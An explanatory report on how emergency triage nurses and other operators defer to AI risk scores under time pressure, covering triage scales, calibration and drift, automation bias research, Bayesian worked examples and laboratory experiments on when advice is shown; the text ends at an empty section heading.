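# Human deference to AI risk scores in time-pressured triage

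## What a triage risk score is and what deferring to it means

Triage is the sorting of patients, alarms or faults by urgency when staff cannot deal with all of them at once. In a hospital emergency department, a nurse usually does this. Suppose a 58-year-old man describes a tightness in his chest that began an hour ago. The nurse measures his pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level, asks about past illnesses and enters the results in his record. Within seconds, the software suggests an urgency level of 3 on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The nurse had been leaning towards 2. Other patients are waiting, and the nurse has to accept the 3 or change it.

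According to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a 2026 interview study, triage nurses have three to five minutes to put together a patient's complaint, vital signs and history. In this report, time pressure means that a nurse has less time than they would otherwise take, because of a deadline, a queue or a patient who is getting worse. Control room operators in power stations and chemical plants face a similar choice about whether to defer when software ranks their alarms.

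An AI risk score is a trained model's estimate, given as a number or category, of how likely a bad outcome is in one case. Deference means letting that estimate settle the decision, whether or not the score is right. An override is a decision that goes against the score, and like deference, it can help or harm the patient.

### The five levels

The scale in this scene is the Emergency Severity Index. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of emergency departments in the United States use it. The nurse works through four questions in order. The first is whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, which makes the case level 1. The second is whether the patient is likely to deteriorate, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress, which makes it level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts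 how many kinds of resource the visit will take, counting all blood and urine tests as one kind and imaging as another. Patients who need several kinds are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. The nurse considers vital signs last. If an adult has a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%, the nurse reconsiders the level and may make it more urgent.

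The handbook's examples of level 2 include chest pain that suggests a possible heart attack but needs no immediate lifesaving treatment. The nurse in the scene therefore has good reason to doubt the score of 3.

Nurses also misjudge triage levels without a model. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which they assigned the correct level 59% of the time. ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for American emergency physicians, describes a much larger study by Sax and colleagues of 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals. Nurses mistriaged one patient in three, and placed only 66% of those who needed life-stabilising treatment in level 1 or 2. Between 50 and 70% of all patients end up in level 3, where waits are long and the likely course of the illness is unclear. These figures are a reason to use a model in triage, but they also mean that nurses' judgement is not a reliable standard for evaluating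 it.

### From vital signs to a flag

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which three American emergency departments adopted between 2021 and 2023. The research group includes employees of the diagnostics company Danaher. The model uses age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems to calculate three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that the patient will need emergency surgery, and that the hospital will admit the patient. The software compares each probability with a threshold to recommend a triage level. If the risk of critical care or emergency surgery exceeds its threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2; otherwise the probability of admission guides the choice among levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommended level with a short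 written explanation and may assign a different level.

To assign the lower levels of the Index, the nurse estimates how many resources a patient will use, while the model estimates whether the patient will stay in hospital. A patient who needs blood tests, a scan and a drip but will almost certainly go home that night is a 3 by the handbook, but the model could plausibly give a 4. Some disagreements between the nurse and the model arise from this difference, not from a mistake by either.

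One way to judge a threshold is to count the patients it flags correctly and incorrectly. For example, if 50 of 1,000 arrivals will need critical care, a threshold might flag 40 of those 50 and 190 of the other 950.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the bad outcome whom the model flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves alone: 760 of 950, also 80%.
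- Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct: 40 of 230, or about 17%.

A nurse who overrode every flag in this example would be right roughly five times in six but would send 40 critically ill people back to the waiting room. The predictive value is low because the outcome is rare. If 200 of the 1,000 patients needed critical care, half of the flags would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Lowering the threshold catches more critically ill patients but also produces more false flags, so where to set it depends on how much worse a missed patient is than a false flag.

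All of these figures are calculated at a single threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the bad outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking.

### Why a confident score can be wrong

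The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, the match between the estimated risk and how often the outcome happens. If a model is well calibrated, then among 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10%, about 10 have the outcome. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing every probability from the model by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but the model would then steer even a woman at extremely high risk away from advanced surgery.

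Real models fail in less extreme ways. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of ten-year heart risk that ranked 2 million patients in the United Kingdom almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the traditional 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select 206.

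Overestimates of this sort can arise when a hospital adopts a model from a place where the disease is more common. Scores can also be too extreme, and this is the fault most likely to mislead someone in a hurry. A model that is too flexible for the amount of data behind it fits chance patterns in its training sample, which is called overfitting. Its high scores are then too high for new patients, and its low scores are too low. For example, it may give a risk of 95% to a group of patients of whom 75% turn out to be seriously ill, and a clinician can't detect the error from the score alone.

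Triage models can also lose calibration over time. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then ran it unchanged on visits from the next six years. The AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but the calibration error, the average gap between estimated and observed risk, rose from 0.012 to 0.047. The model's forecast of beds needed, almost exact at the start, was off by about seven a day. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed this decline. Retraining every six months held the calibration error to 0.026. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) reports a similar decline in a model for a children's emergency department, with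 an error of 0.031 under weekly retraining and 0.052 without retraining.

Triage nurses see little of this. A threshold can turn a 12% risk and a 60% risk into the same suggested level, so a nurse who sees only the level cannot tell whether the patient's risk was close to the threshold or far from it.

### Agreement is not deference

A nurse can fail by accepting an incorrect suggestion or by rejecting a correct one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, call the first failure overreliance and the second underreliance.

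| | Nurse accepts | Nurse rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate override |

An agreement rate is the easiest figure for a hospital to collect, but it counts all accepted suggestions together, whether they were right or wrong. For example, if a model suggests the right triage level for 90 of 100 patients, Nurse A might accept those 90 suggestions and correct the other 10. Nurse B might accept 80 of the right suggestions, override the other 10 right ones, and accept all 10 wrong ones. Both agree with the model 90% of the time, but A makes no errors and B makes 20. Nurse C, who accepts every suggestion without looking, agrees 100% of the time and makes 10 errors, fewer than B, so complete deference is not always the worst policy.

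To identify deference, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without the advice. The agreement rate doesn't show this, even when split into its two rows, because a nurse who accepts a wrong 3 might have chosen 3 unaided. According to the figures from Sax and colleagues, nurses make errors of that kind every day.

### Automation bias, from the cockpit onwards

Psychologists first studied this problem in pilots. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which pilots faced a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the healthy engine, and three-quarters did so despite contrary evidence from their other instruments. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same mistake.

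In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave the standard definition of the phenomenon as errors that arise when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong machine output, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. At the triage desk, moving the man with chest pain down to level 3 because the screen shows a 3 would be a commission error. Overlooking a deteriorating patient in the waiting room because no flag has appeared would be an omission error.

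The clearest early measurement of deference comes from an experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA on the work of the 1990s. Eighty undergraduates tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a correct gauge or map was on the same screen.

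The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84 for those without it, because the aid was usually right. They also underestimated it, guessing that its announcements and instructions were about 82% reliable when the true figure was 94%. People can apparently rely on a machine that they consider mediocre, so a survey in which nurses express doubts about a triage tool is weak evidence that they check its suggestions.

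Automation bias overlaps with complacency, which is reduced monitoring of a machine that seems to be working. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that experts show it as well as beginners. Unlike complacency, automation bias concerns what people decide rather than where they look, so a nurse can read every vital sign carefully and still defer to the score. Jovchevski and colleagues call this the strong form of automation bias, in which the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. In their weak form, the person never consults the evidence, which is nearly the same as complacency.

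Both forms require that evidence against the machine's output was available. Jovchevski and colleagues add that errors under an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept. In triage, a nurse with four minutes can usually look at the patient again, but an operator with dozens of alarms a minute may have no chance to open the display that contradicts the software. Calling the operator's error a bias would blame the operator for a fault in the staffing or the alarm system.

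### Two ways to measure the pull of advice

Both of the usual measures require a person's answers from before and after the advice. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step design. Twenty of the 22 also used novices, which limits how well their results apply to hospitals. Routine triage software often doesn't record a first answer, because the nurse sees the suggestion before choosing a level.

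In a negative consultation, a person changes a right first answer to a wrong one after wrong machine advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, measures automation bias by counting these cases. The count is useful because it excludes people who were wrong from the start, but the percentage depends heavily on the denominator. Eight negative consultations in 100 decisions make a rate of 8%. If only 20 of those decisions combined a right first answer with wrong advice, the rate is 40% of the decisions in which a negative consultation was possible.

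Weight of advice applies where people give a number. It is the share of the distance between their first estimate and the advice that they move:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Say a nurse puts a patient's chance of needing intensive care at 20%, the model shows 60%, and the nurse settles on 30%. The weight given to the advice is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. Moving away from the advice gives a negative value, and the formula is undefined if the first estimate already equals the advice, because it divides by zero. Rosbach and colleagues report that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, while general practitioners who received AI estimates of cancer risk moved about 54%.

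The formula doesn't include the patient's real risk, so a high weight is not necessarily a mistake. If the real risk was 60%, the nurse who stopped at 30% relied on the model too little. The measure also works better for percentages than for triage levels. A nurse who starts at level 4 and sees the model give a 3 will nearly always either stay or switch, so the weight will nearly always be 0 or 1. For levels, it is more informative to count how many right answers nurses abandon and how many wrong answers they correct after seeing the model's.

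## When a hurried operator should follow the score

Whether a nurse should follow a risk score depends on how accurate the score is compared with the nurse's own judgement in the time available. Time pressure usually makes the nurse less accurate, while a model calculates the same score from the same data however long the queue is. A nurse who would do better to override the score with more time may therefore do better to follow it when rushed.

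### A worked example

In a hypothetical emergency department, 5% of arriving patients are critically ill. The software flags 80% of these patients (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). A hurried nurse identifies 70% of the critically ill patients and clears 80% of the others. With enough time, the same nurse would identify 90% and clear 95%. We assume for now that the errors are independent, meaning that within each group, critically ill or not, the nurse is no more likely to be wrong about the patients the software gets wrong.

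Bayes' rule combines these figures into a risk for each patient. It multiplies the odds of critical illness by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, which is how many times as common that evidence is among critically ill patients as among others:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio of the flag × likelihood ratio of the nurse's judgement

Before the software or the nurse assesses a patient, the odds that the patient is critically ill are 5 to 95, or 1/19. A flag from the software has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.10 = 8, and a hurried nurse's judgement that the patient is not critical has one of 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. If the software flags a patient whom the hurried nurse would clear, the odds become 1/19 × 8 × 0.375 = 3/19, which is a risk of 13.6%. Equivalently, out of 1,000 arrivals, the software would flag 12 critically ill patients and 76 others whom the hurried nurse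 would clear, and 12 of 88 is 13.6%.

| Risk that the patient is critically ill | Hurried nurse | Unhurried nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, but nurse judges not critical | 13.6% | 4.2% |
| No flag, but nurse judges critical | 3.9% | 17.4% |
| Flag, and nurse judges critical | 59.6% | 88.3% |
| No flag, and nurse judges not critical | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The nurse also needs to know what level of risk justifies moving a patient up the queue. Suppose that missing a critically ill patient is nine times as bad as upgrading someone needlessly. If the risk is p, the expected harm is 9p from leaving the patient in place and 1 − p from upgrading. The two are equal at 10%, so upgrading is the better choice above that risk. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* applies the same reasoning to prostate cancer. A man who would accept a biopsy at a risk of 20%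 but not below it treats a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

With a 10% threshold, the hurried nurse should follow the flag in both kinds of disagreement, while the unhurried nurse should override it in both. The difference comes only from the nurse's time, since the patients and the software are the same.

Suppose a needless upgrade counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss counts as 9. A hurried nurse who always follows the flag then causes 185 units of harm per 1,000 patients, from 10 misses and 95 needless upgrades. A hurried nurse who ignores the flag causes 325 units, and an unhurried nurse who ignores it causes 92.5. Following the flag is therefore the better policy for a hurried nurse, but giving the nurse enough time would halve the harm.

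The hurried nurse should follow the flag in both kinds of disagreement only if a miss is between about 6 and 24 times as bad as a needless upgrade. If a miss were 30 times as bad, the nurse should upgrade whenever either the flag or their own judgement points to critical illness, and if it were 5 times as bad, only when both do. The nurse's accuracy can also fall between the two extremes. If it equals the flag's, the patient's risk of critical illness is 8.6% in either kind of disagreement, so the nurse should upgrade only when both point to critical illness.

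A yes-or-no judgement also leaves out how strong a nurse's impression is. To justify upgrading an unflagged patient in this example, a sign must be at least 9.5 times as common among critically ill patients as among others. Blue lips might well meet that standard, but a vague unease might not. To justify leaving a flagged patient in place, a reassuring sign must be about 3.8 times as common among patients who are not critically ill as among those who are. Even a nurse who should usually defer to the score should therefore override it when the evidence is strong enough.

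### Relaxing the assumptions

Errors are unlikely to be independent when the nurse and the model use the same vital signs. Hurry can make this worse, because a nurse who guesses a breathing rate instead of counting it misleads both themselves and the model. Suppose the hurried nurse and the flag each keep the same overall accuracy, but the number of critically ill patients they both miss rises from 3 to 7 per 1,000 arrivals, and the number of other patients they both wrongly suspect rises from 19 to 57. The risk of critical illness then falls from 60% to 36% when both suspect it, and rises from 0.4% to 1.0% when neither does. The case for following the flag in disagreements becomes stronger, with a risk of 17.4% for patients whom only the flag picks out and 2.2% for those whom only the nurse does. Shared errors make agreement less informative, so a nurse should be less reassured by a score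 that matches their first impression.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether professionals allow for this overlap. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without a model's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. There was no time limit. The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the combined opinion of five specialists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the model's but did not improve their accuracy on average. It improved accuracy when the model's prediction was confident that a disease was absent and reduced accuracy when the prediction was uncertain.

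Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists who used AI predictions with an ideal user of Bayes' rule. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 is full weight. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had just read. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, while the ideal user would have lowered them. Giving the AI too little weight still moves a person's estimate in the right direction, so it cannot make decisions worse than having no AI, but ignoring the overlap can move the estimate in the wrong direction and make decisions worse. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not use, did improve the radiologists' accuracy. An operator therefore adds most by looking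 for evidence that the AI lacks.

A model can also be worse for one group of patients. Suppose the flag catches only 40% of critically ill patients in a group with unusual symptoms, while its specificity stays at 90%. When a hurried nurse and the flag disagree about a patient in this group, the risk is 7.3% if only the flag indicates critical illness and 10.9% if only the nurse does. The nurse should now override the flag in both cases, despite the hurry. But a nurse who knows only the overall sensitivity can't identify the patients for whom deference is a mistake, because that figure would still be 80% if the group made up a tenth of critically ill patients and the flag caught about 84% of the others.

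The nurse may also be wrong about the flag's accuracy. If its specificity has drifted from 90% to 70% and nobody has told the nurse, they will assume a 13.6% risk for a flagged patient they would otherwise have cleared. The true risk is 5%, the same as for any arriving patient. Following the flag is then a reasonable decision based on wrong information, and the remedy is to give nurses the correct specificity, not to tell them to be more sceptical.

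People can also defer too little. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people looked for a signal with or without a diagnostic aid. Their use of the aid fell furthest short of the best strategy when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which are the conditions that most favour deference. In *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance*, people searching simulated baggage with an aid that was right 93% of the time performed about as well as someone who deferred to it at random half the time. In the worked example, a hurried nurse who followed the flag in a random half of disagreements would incur 255 units of harm per 1,000 patients, compared with 185 for always following it.

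The last assumption is that spending time on one patient does not harm the others. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets out two risk thresholds for a doctor who can order a test before treating. The doctor withholds treatment if the patient's risk is below the lower threshold, treats at once if it is above the upper one, and tests if it is in between. In triage, the test is a second look at the patient. When the queue is long, a second look delays care for more people, so it is worthwhile for a narrower range of risks.

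In the worked example, an unhurried assessment saves 92.5 units per 1,000 patients compared with a hurried one that follows the flag, which is equivalent to about one miss for every 100 patients. Roughly, then, longer assessments are worthwhile only if the delay does less harm than that. If 15 patients arrive each hour, a nurse who spends four minutes on each keeps up, but one who spends six sees only ten an hour. After four hours, 20 extra people are waiting, and on average one of them is critically ill. Software does not necessarily remove this trade-off, since AI predictions slowed the radiologists in Agarwal's study by 4%.

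### Why people defer in a hurry

Bayes' rule gives the best decision but doesn't explain what people do. Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations of deference, and these differ in how they predict time pressure will affect it.

One explanation for deference is that people follow a machine to save effort. Checking a score takes time and concentration, so people with less time should defer more and look at less of the other evidence. They should defer less when mistakes have worse consequences for them. This behaviour can be rational and still lead to worse decisions. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, modelled someone who receives accurate advice, understands it perfectly and then decides how much effort to spend gathering more information. Even if the person stops checking, advice never makes their average decision worse when only two conditions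 are possible (such as critically ill or not), but it can when there are three or more.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a patient may have a mild illness that treatment helps slightly, a severe illness that it helps a great deal, or a condition that makes treatment dangerous. Without advice, the doctor finds a diagnostic test worth the effort. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip the test. Treatment decisions then become worse on average, although the doctor is better off when the saved effort is included. Chen and colleagues also show that making harmful advice more informative can increase the harm before reducing it. Triage involves several urgency levels and many possible illnesses, so the guarantee for two conditions does not cover it.

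*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) studies a similar model and finds that accurate machine input can make people think harder instead of saving them effort, specifically when time pressure or multitasking limits them most. For example, a nurse who would otherwise have waved a patient through might see a flag and decide to look more closely. In the model, the input always improves overall accuracy, but it can increase one kind of error, such as false positives.

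A second explanation is reduced attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias both arise from how people divide their attention. If so, the amount of competing work should matter more than the deadline. A nurse with two minutes and one patient might check the score more carefully than a nurse with ten minutes, three patients and a ringing phone. Eye movements provide a direct test of reduced attention. Radiologists looked less often and for less time at mammograms that an AI had wrongly cleared, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Less looking also fits the saved-effort account, so a researcher would need to vary the stakes and the competing work separately to tell the two explanations apart.

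After studying people who ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, John Lee and Neville Moray proposed in the 1990s that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. If this is right, time pressure would increase deference only among people whose self-confidence it lowers. A nurse who feels as capable as ever in a rush would keep overriding the score, even if their accuracy had fallen. Pathologists with more confidence in their own ability gave AI advice slightly less weight in the study by Rosbach and colleagues, as Lee and Moray's account would predict. *Trust in automation*, a later review by Lee and Katrina See, describes trust as developing through analysis, analogy and feeling. A nurse with seconds to decide has little time for analysis, so their trust may also be less considered.

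Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first number one sees and adjust too little. If adjustment takes time, a deadline should cut it short, so a hurried nurse should stay closer to whichever came first, the AI's score or their own estimate. The other accounts do not predict that the effect of time pressure depends on this order. The pathologists' average weight of advice was 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it. This increase fits anchoring on the AI's number, but it also fits the explanations that hurried people save effort or lose confidence in themselves.

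The psychologist Gary Klein offered a more favourable view of fast decisions, based on interviews with fire commanders. He found that experienced commanders rarely compared options. They recognised a situation as a familiar type, thought of a suitable response and imagined how it would play out before acting. Because recognition is quick, time pressure should harm experts less than beginners and increase their deference less, but experts should lose this advantage in unfamiliar cases. Recognition also depends on feedback, and a nurse who never learns what happened to the patients they sent back to the waiting room has little chance to find out which patterns mattered.

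Several of these mechanisms could affect the same nurse. Experiments that vary the time allowed can separate them only if they also vary the order of advice, the competing work or the person's experience.

### Responding to alarms and to silence

People also respond differently to a flag and to the absence of one. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer calls acting on an alarm "compliance" and not acting when there is no alarm "reliance", a narrower meaning than in "overreliance". Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

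How far compliance is justified depends on the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, and how far reliance is justified depends on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct. In the worked example, about 30% of flags and 98.8% of silences are correct. A nurse with no other information should still comply with the flag, because 30% is well above the 10% threshold.

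Daily experience may mislead the nurse about when to trust the software. If the nurse triages 50 patients in a shift, the software will produce about five false flags per shift and miss one critically ill patient every two shifts. The nurse discovers most false flags within minutes or hours, but may never hear about the missed patient. The nurse may therefore follow flags less often, even though they are worth following. This pattern is relevant to hospital alerts that staff ignore. The nurse may also come to rely more on the absence of a flag without any evidence that doing so is safe.

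Laboratory experiments show that the two responses are not fully separate. False alarms usually weaken both, while misses mainly weaken reliance. A person who has seen many false alarms may conclude that the whole system is poor and start checking even when it raises no alarm. The difference persists when people learn after every case whether the system was right, so it cannot be fully explained by false alarms being easier to notice than misses. People may also fear overlooking a real danger more than acting needlessly, so any doubt about the system makes them check when there is no alarm.

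People sometimes keep complying with warnings despite false alarms. *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports that students partly adjusted to the quality of a warning but kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. Worthless warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information the students were judging. A triage screen that places the suggested level among the vital signs could have the same effect.

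In control rooms, time pressure makes it more important to distinguish complying with alarms from relying on their absence. An operator who complies with every alarm during an alarm flood soon runs out of time. Leaving the parts of the plant with no alarm unchecked saves time, but this is reasonable only if the system rarely misses a fault, and operators have fewer chances to learn its miss rate than its false alarm rate.

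### Telling justified deference from bias

A single wrong decision cannot show that a nurse deferred too much. In the worked example, the hurried nurse's judgment differs from the flag for 266 of 1,000 patients. Following the flag each time is the best policy, even though the flag is wrong for 83 of them. All 83 are cases of overreliance by the usual definition.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a better test. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's recommendation over their own, and compare it with the level a perfectly rational person would choose given the same information. In the worked example, the right level is 100% for the hurried nurse and 0% for the unhurried one.

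Guo and colleagues divide the resulting loss into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, as when a nurse defers to the AI on patients with unusual symptoms and overrides it for everyone else. They measure both losses by their effect on outcomes, because following the AI too often or too rarely does little harm when the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right.

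To apply this test, a hospital needs nurses' own first judgements, made under the same time limit as in normal work. A comparison with unhurried judgements would make justified deference look like bias. It then needs to find out how many patients in each kind of disagreement were critically ill. This is difficult because an upgraded patient is treated earlier, which may prevent the outcome the model predicted. An expert panel can review the records instead, as in the radiology experiment, but it may share the nurses' blind spots.

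Changes in deference help show whether it is justified. If it is, nurses should follow the score less often for groups in which they know it performs badly, and override it when they see a sign strong enough to outweigh it. A nurse who reads such a sign, understands it and still accepts a lower urgency level because of the score is showing automation bias, however long the queue is. Eye movements or unopened records are not enough to prove bias, because a nurse may skip a check to spare other patients a delay.

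The clearest evidence of whether nurses follow the score because they are short of time would come from observing what they do when the queue clears. Nurses whose unhurried judgement is better than the score should then return to that judgement. If they keep following the score at the same rate, time pressure no longer explains their deference.

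## Laboratory experiments that vary the time allowed

In a laboratory, a researcher can set the time limit, decide how often the machine is wrong and know the right answer to every case. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested in this setting whether people defer more to the machine when they are short of time. Their results conflict, and their participants were mostly volunteers with no professional experience of the task.

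### Drone images and luggage

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time allowed. People with less time depended on the aid more. This improved the joint performance of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable, and harmed it when the aid was unreliable. Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might correct underreliance on reliable automation.

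Time pressure can improve people's use of a good aid only if they use it poorly when they have plenty of time. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes an experiment by Rice and Keller in which people given enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply with the aid and matched or beat its performance. Tunstall and Rice then varied the difficulty of the search as well as the time, and found that time pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find. People who can spot a target at a glance have little to gain from an aid, so a deadline that pushes them to use it does little good.

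Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people inspect X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Participants worked alone, with a highly reliable aid, or with an aid of low reliability. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either of the two experiments, and person and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone.

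In a follow-up experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices had either 5 or 10 seconds to search each bag for a gun or knife. After a glimpse of the whole image, they could see only one small rectangle at a time, which they moved with a mouse, so the computer could measure how much of the bag they examined. For half of the bags, a red or green signal showed beforehand whether an aid had classified the bag as containing a weapon. The aid was right 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one miss in every 60 bags.

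People with 10 seconds judged 90.4% of bags correctly, compared with 83.7% for people with 5 seconds. The aid did not reduce this gap, and participants were slightly less accurate with it (86.3%) than without it (88.3%). They stopped searching harmless bags earlier with the aid, and the size of this effect did not detectably differ between the two time limits.

Rieger and colleagues suggest several reasons why time pressure did not increase dependence in their experiment, although it had in Rice's. The earlier studies used much tighter limits, which may have forced people to follow the aid. The luggage aid was also only moderately reliable, and the task was easy enough for people to do better alone. The participants behaved sensibly by the decision rule for the hurried nurse, because with 5 seconds a bag they were still about as accurate as the aid and had no reason to follow it more.

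Most of the extra errors under time pressure were missed weapons. Accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points for bags that contained a weapon and by 4.0 points for harmless bags. The rules may have contributed, because a bag counted as cleared if the participant ran out of time. A triage queue has a similar default, because a patient whom nobody moves up stays where they are.

### Advice before or after the person's own look

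The two luggage experiments of 2020 differed in when the aid gave its advice. In the first, the advice came before people inspected the bag, and time pressure harmed performance with or without the aid. In the second, people inspected the bag first, and those with the aid then saw its advice before giving a final answer. Time pressure harmed only those without the aid. Rieger and Manzey concluded that an aid can protect against the effects of time pressure, but only if its advice follows the person's own assessment. A plausible reason is that later advice can correct a hurried inspection, whereas advice that comes first can replace part of the inspection.

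In their next study, *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people searched simulated medical images for target letters, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. The time limit changed from image to image in one experiment and between blocks of images in the other. In both, time pressure made people who worked alone worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but it did not harm the performance of those who had the aid.

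People also searched less of the image under time pressure, and less when they had the aid, which Rieger and Manzey interpret as following the aid without thoroughly checking it. They still performed worse than the aid alone at both time limits. Accuracy can therefore hold steady in a rush even though people are checking less, so a hospital that tracked only accuracy might not notice the change until the software began to fail.

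*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders in a task closer to triage. Online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and the participant had to choose one medicine. The best choice scored 1, a correct but poorer one scored 0.5 and a wrong one scored 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a poorer one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an average score of 0.70. It also gave a short reason that participants could check against the rules.

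Swaroop and colleagues created time pressure with two on-screen timers. One counted down the shift, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien and turned red when the time ran out, though participants could continue after that. Participants who gave their own answer first had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider it once the advice appeared.

In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked one 20-minute shift, with or without the clocks. Some never saw advice, some always saw it before answering, some always answered before seeing it, and some had a random mix of the three. In each cell of the table, the figure without clocks comes first.

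| Arrangement | Average score | Seconds per alien | Share of flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 / 0.51 | 86 / 44 | not applicable |
| Advice first | 0.77 / 0.74 | 76 / 41 | 41% / 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 / 0.76 | 79 / 55 | 36% / 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 / 0.73 | 76 / 54 | 50% / 44% |

Time pressure significantly increased overreliance, from 41% to 59%, when people saw the advice before answering. The increase was smaller and only marginally significant when they answered first. Overreliance here means accepting flawed advice, which includes recommendations of poorer medicines that still worked, so the 59% overstates how often people accepted advice that was plainly wrong.

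The same behaviour looks better when judged by participants' scores. Time pressure lowered the average score by 0.15 for people without advice but by only 0.03 for people who saw advice first. Seeing the advice first raised the average score by 0.11 without time pressure and by 0.23 with it. Participants followed more bad advice when they were hurried, but they also needed the good advice more.

Whether people should see the advice before or after giving their own answer depends on the queue. At the average speeds under time pressure, a person who saw the advice first would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, and one who answered first would treat about 22. Multiplying these numbers by the average scores gives totals of about 22 and 17 points. Seeing the advice first is better by this measure, which counts every wrong medicine as equally harmful. In triage, though, missing one heart attack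 could do more harm than several quick, correct decisions about sprained ankles do good.

Without time pressure, people given the random mix overrelied on advice shown first more than people who always saw it first did. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, meaning that people rely more on advice they see less often. The effect matters for software that scores only some patients, but they did not find it under time pressure, possibly because overreliance was already high.

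### How long the effect of a deadline lasts

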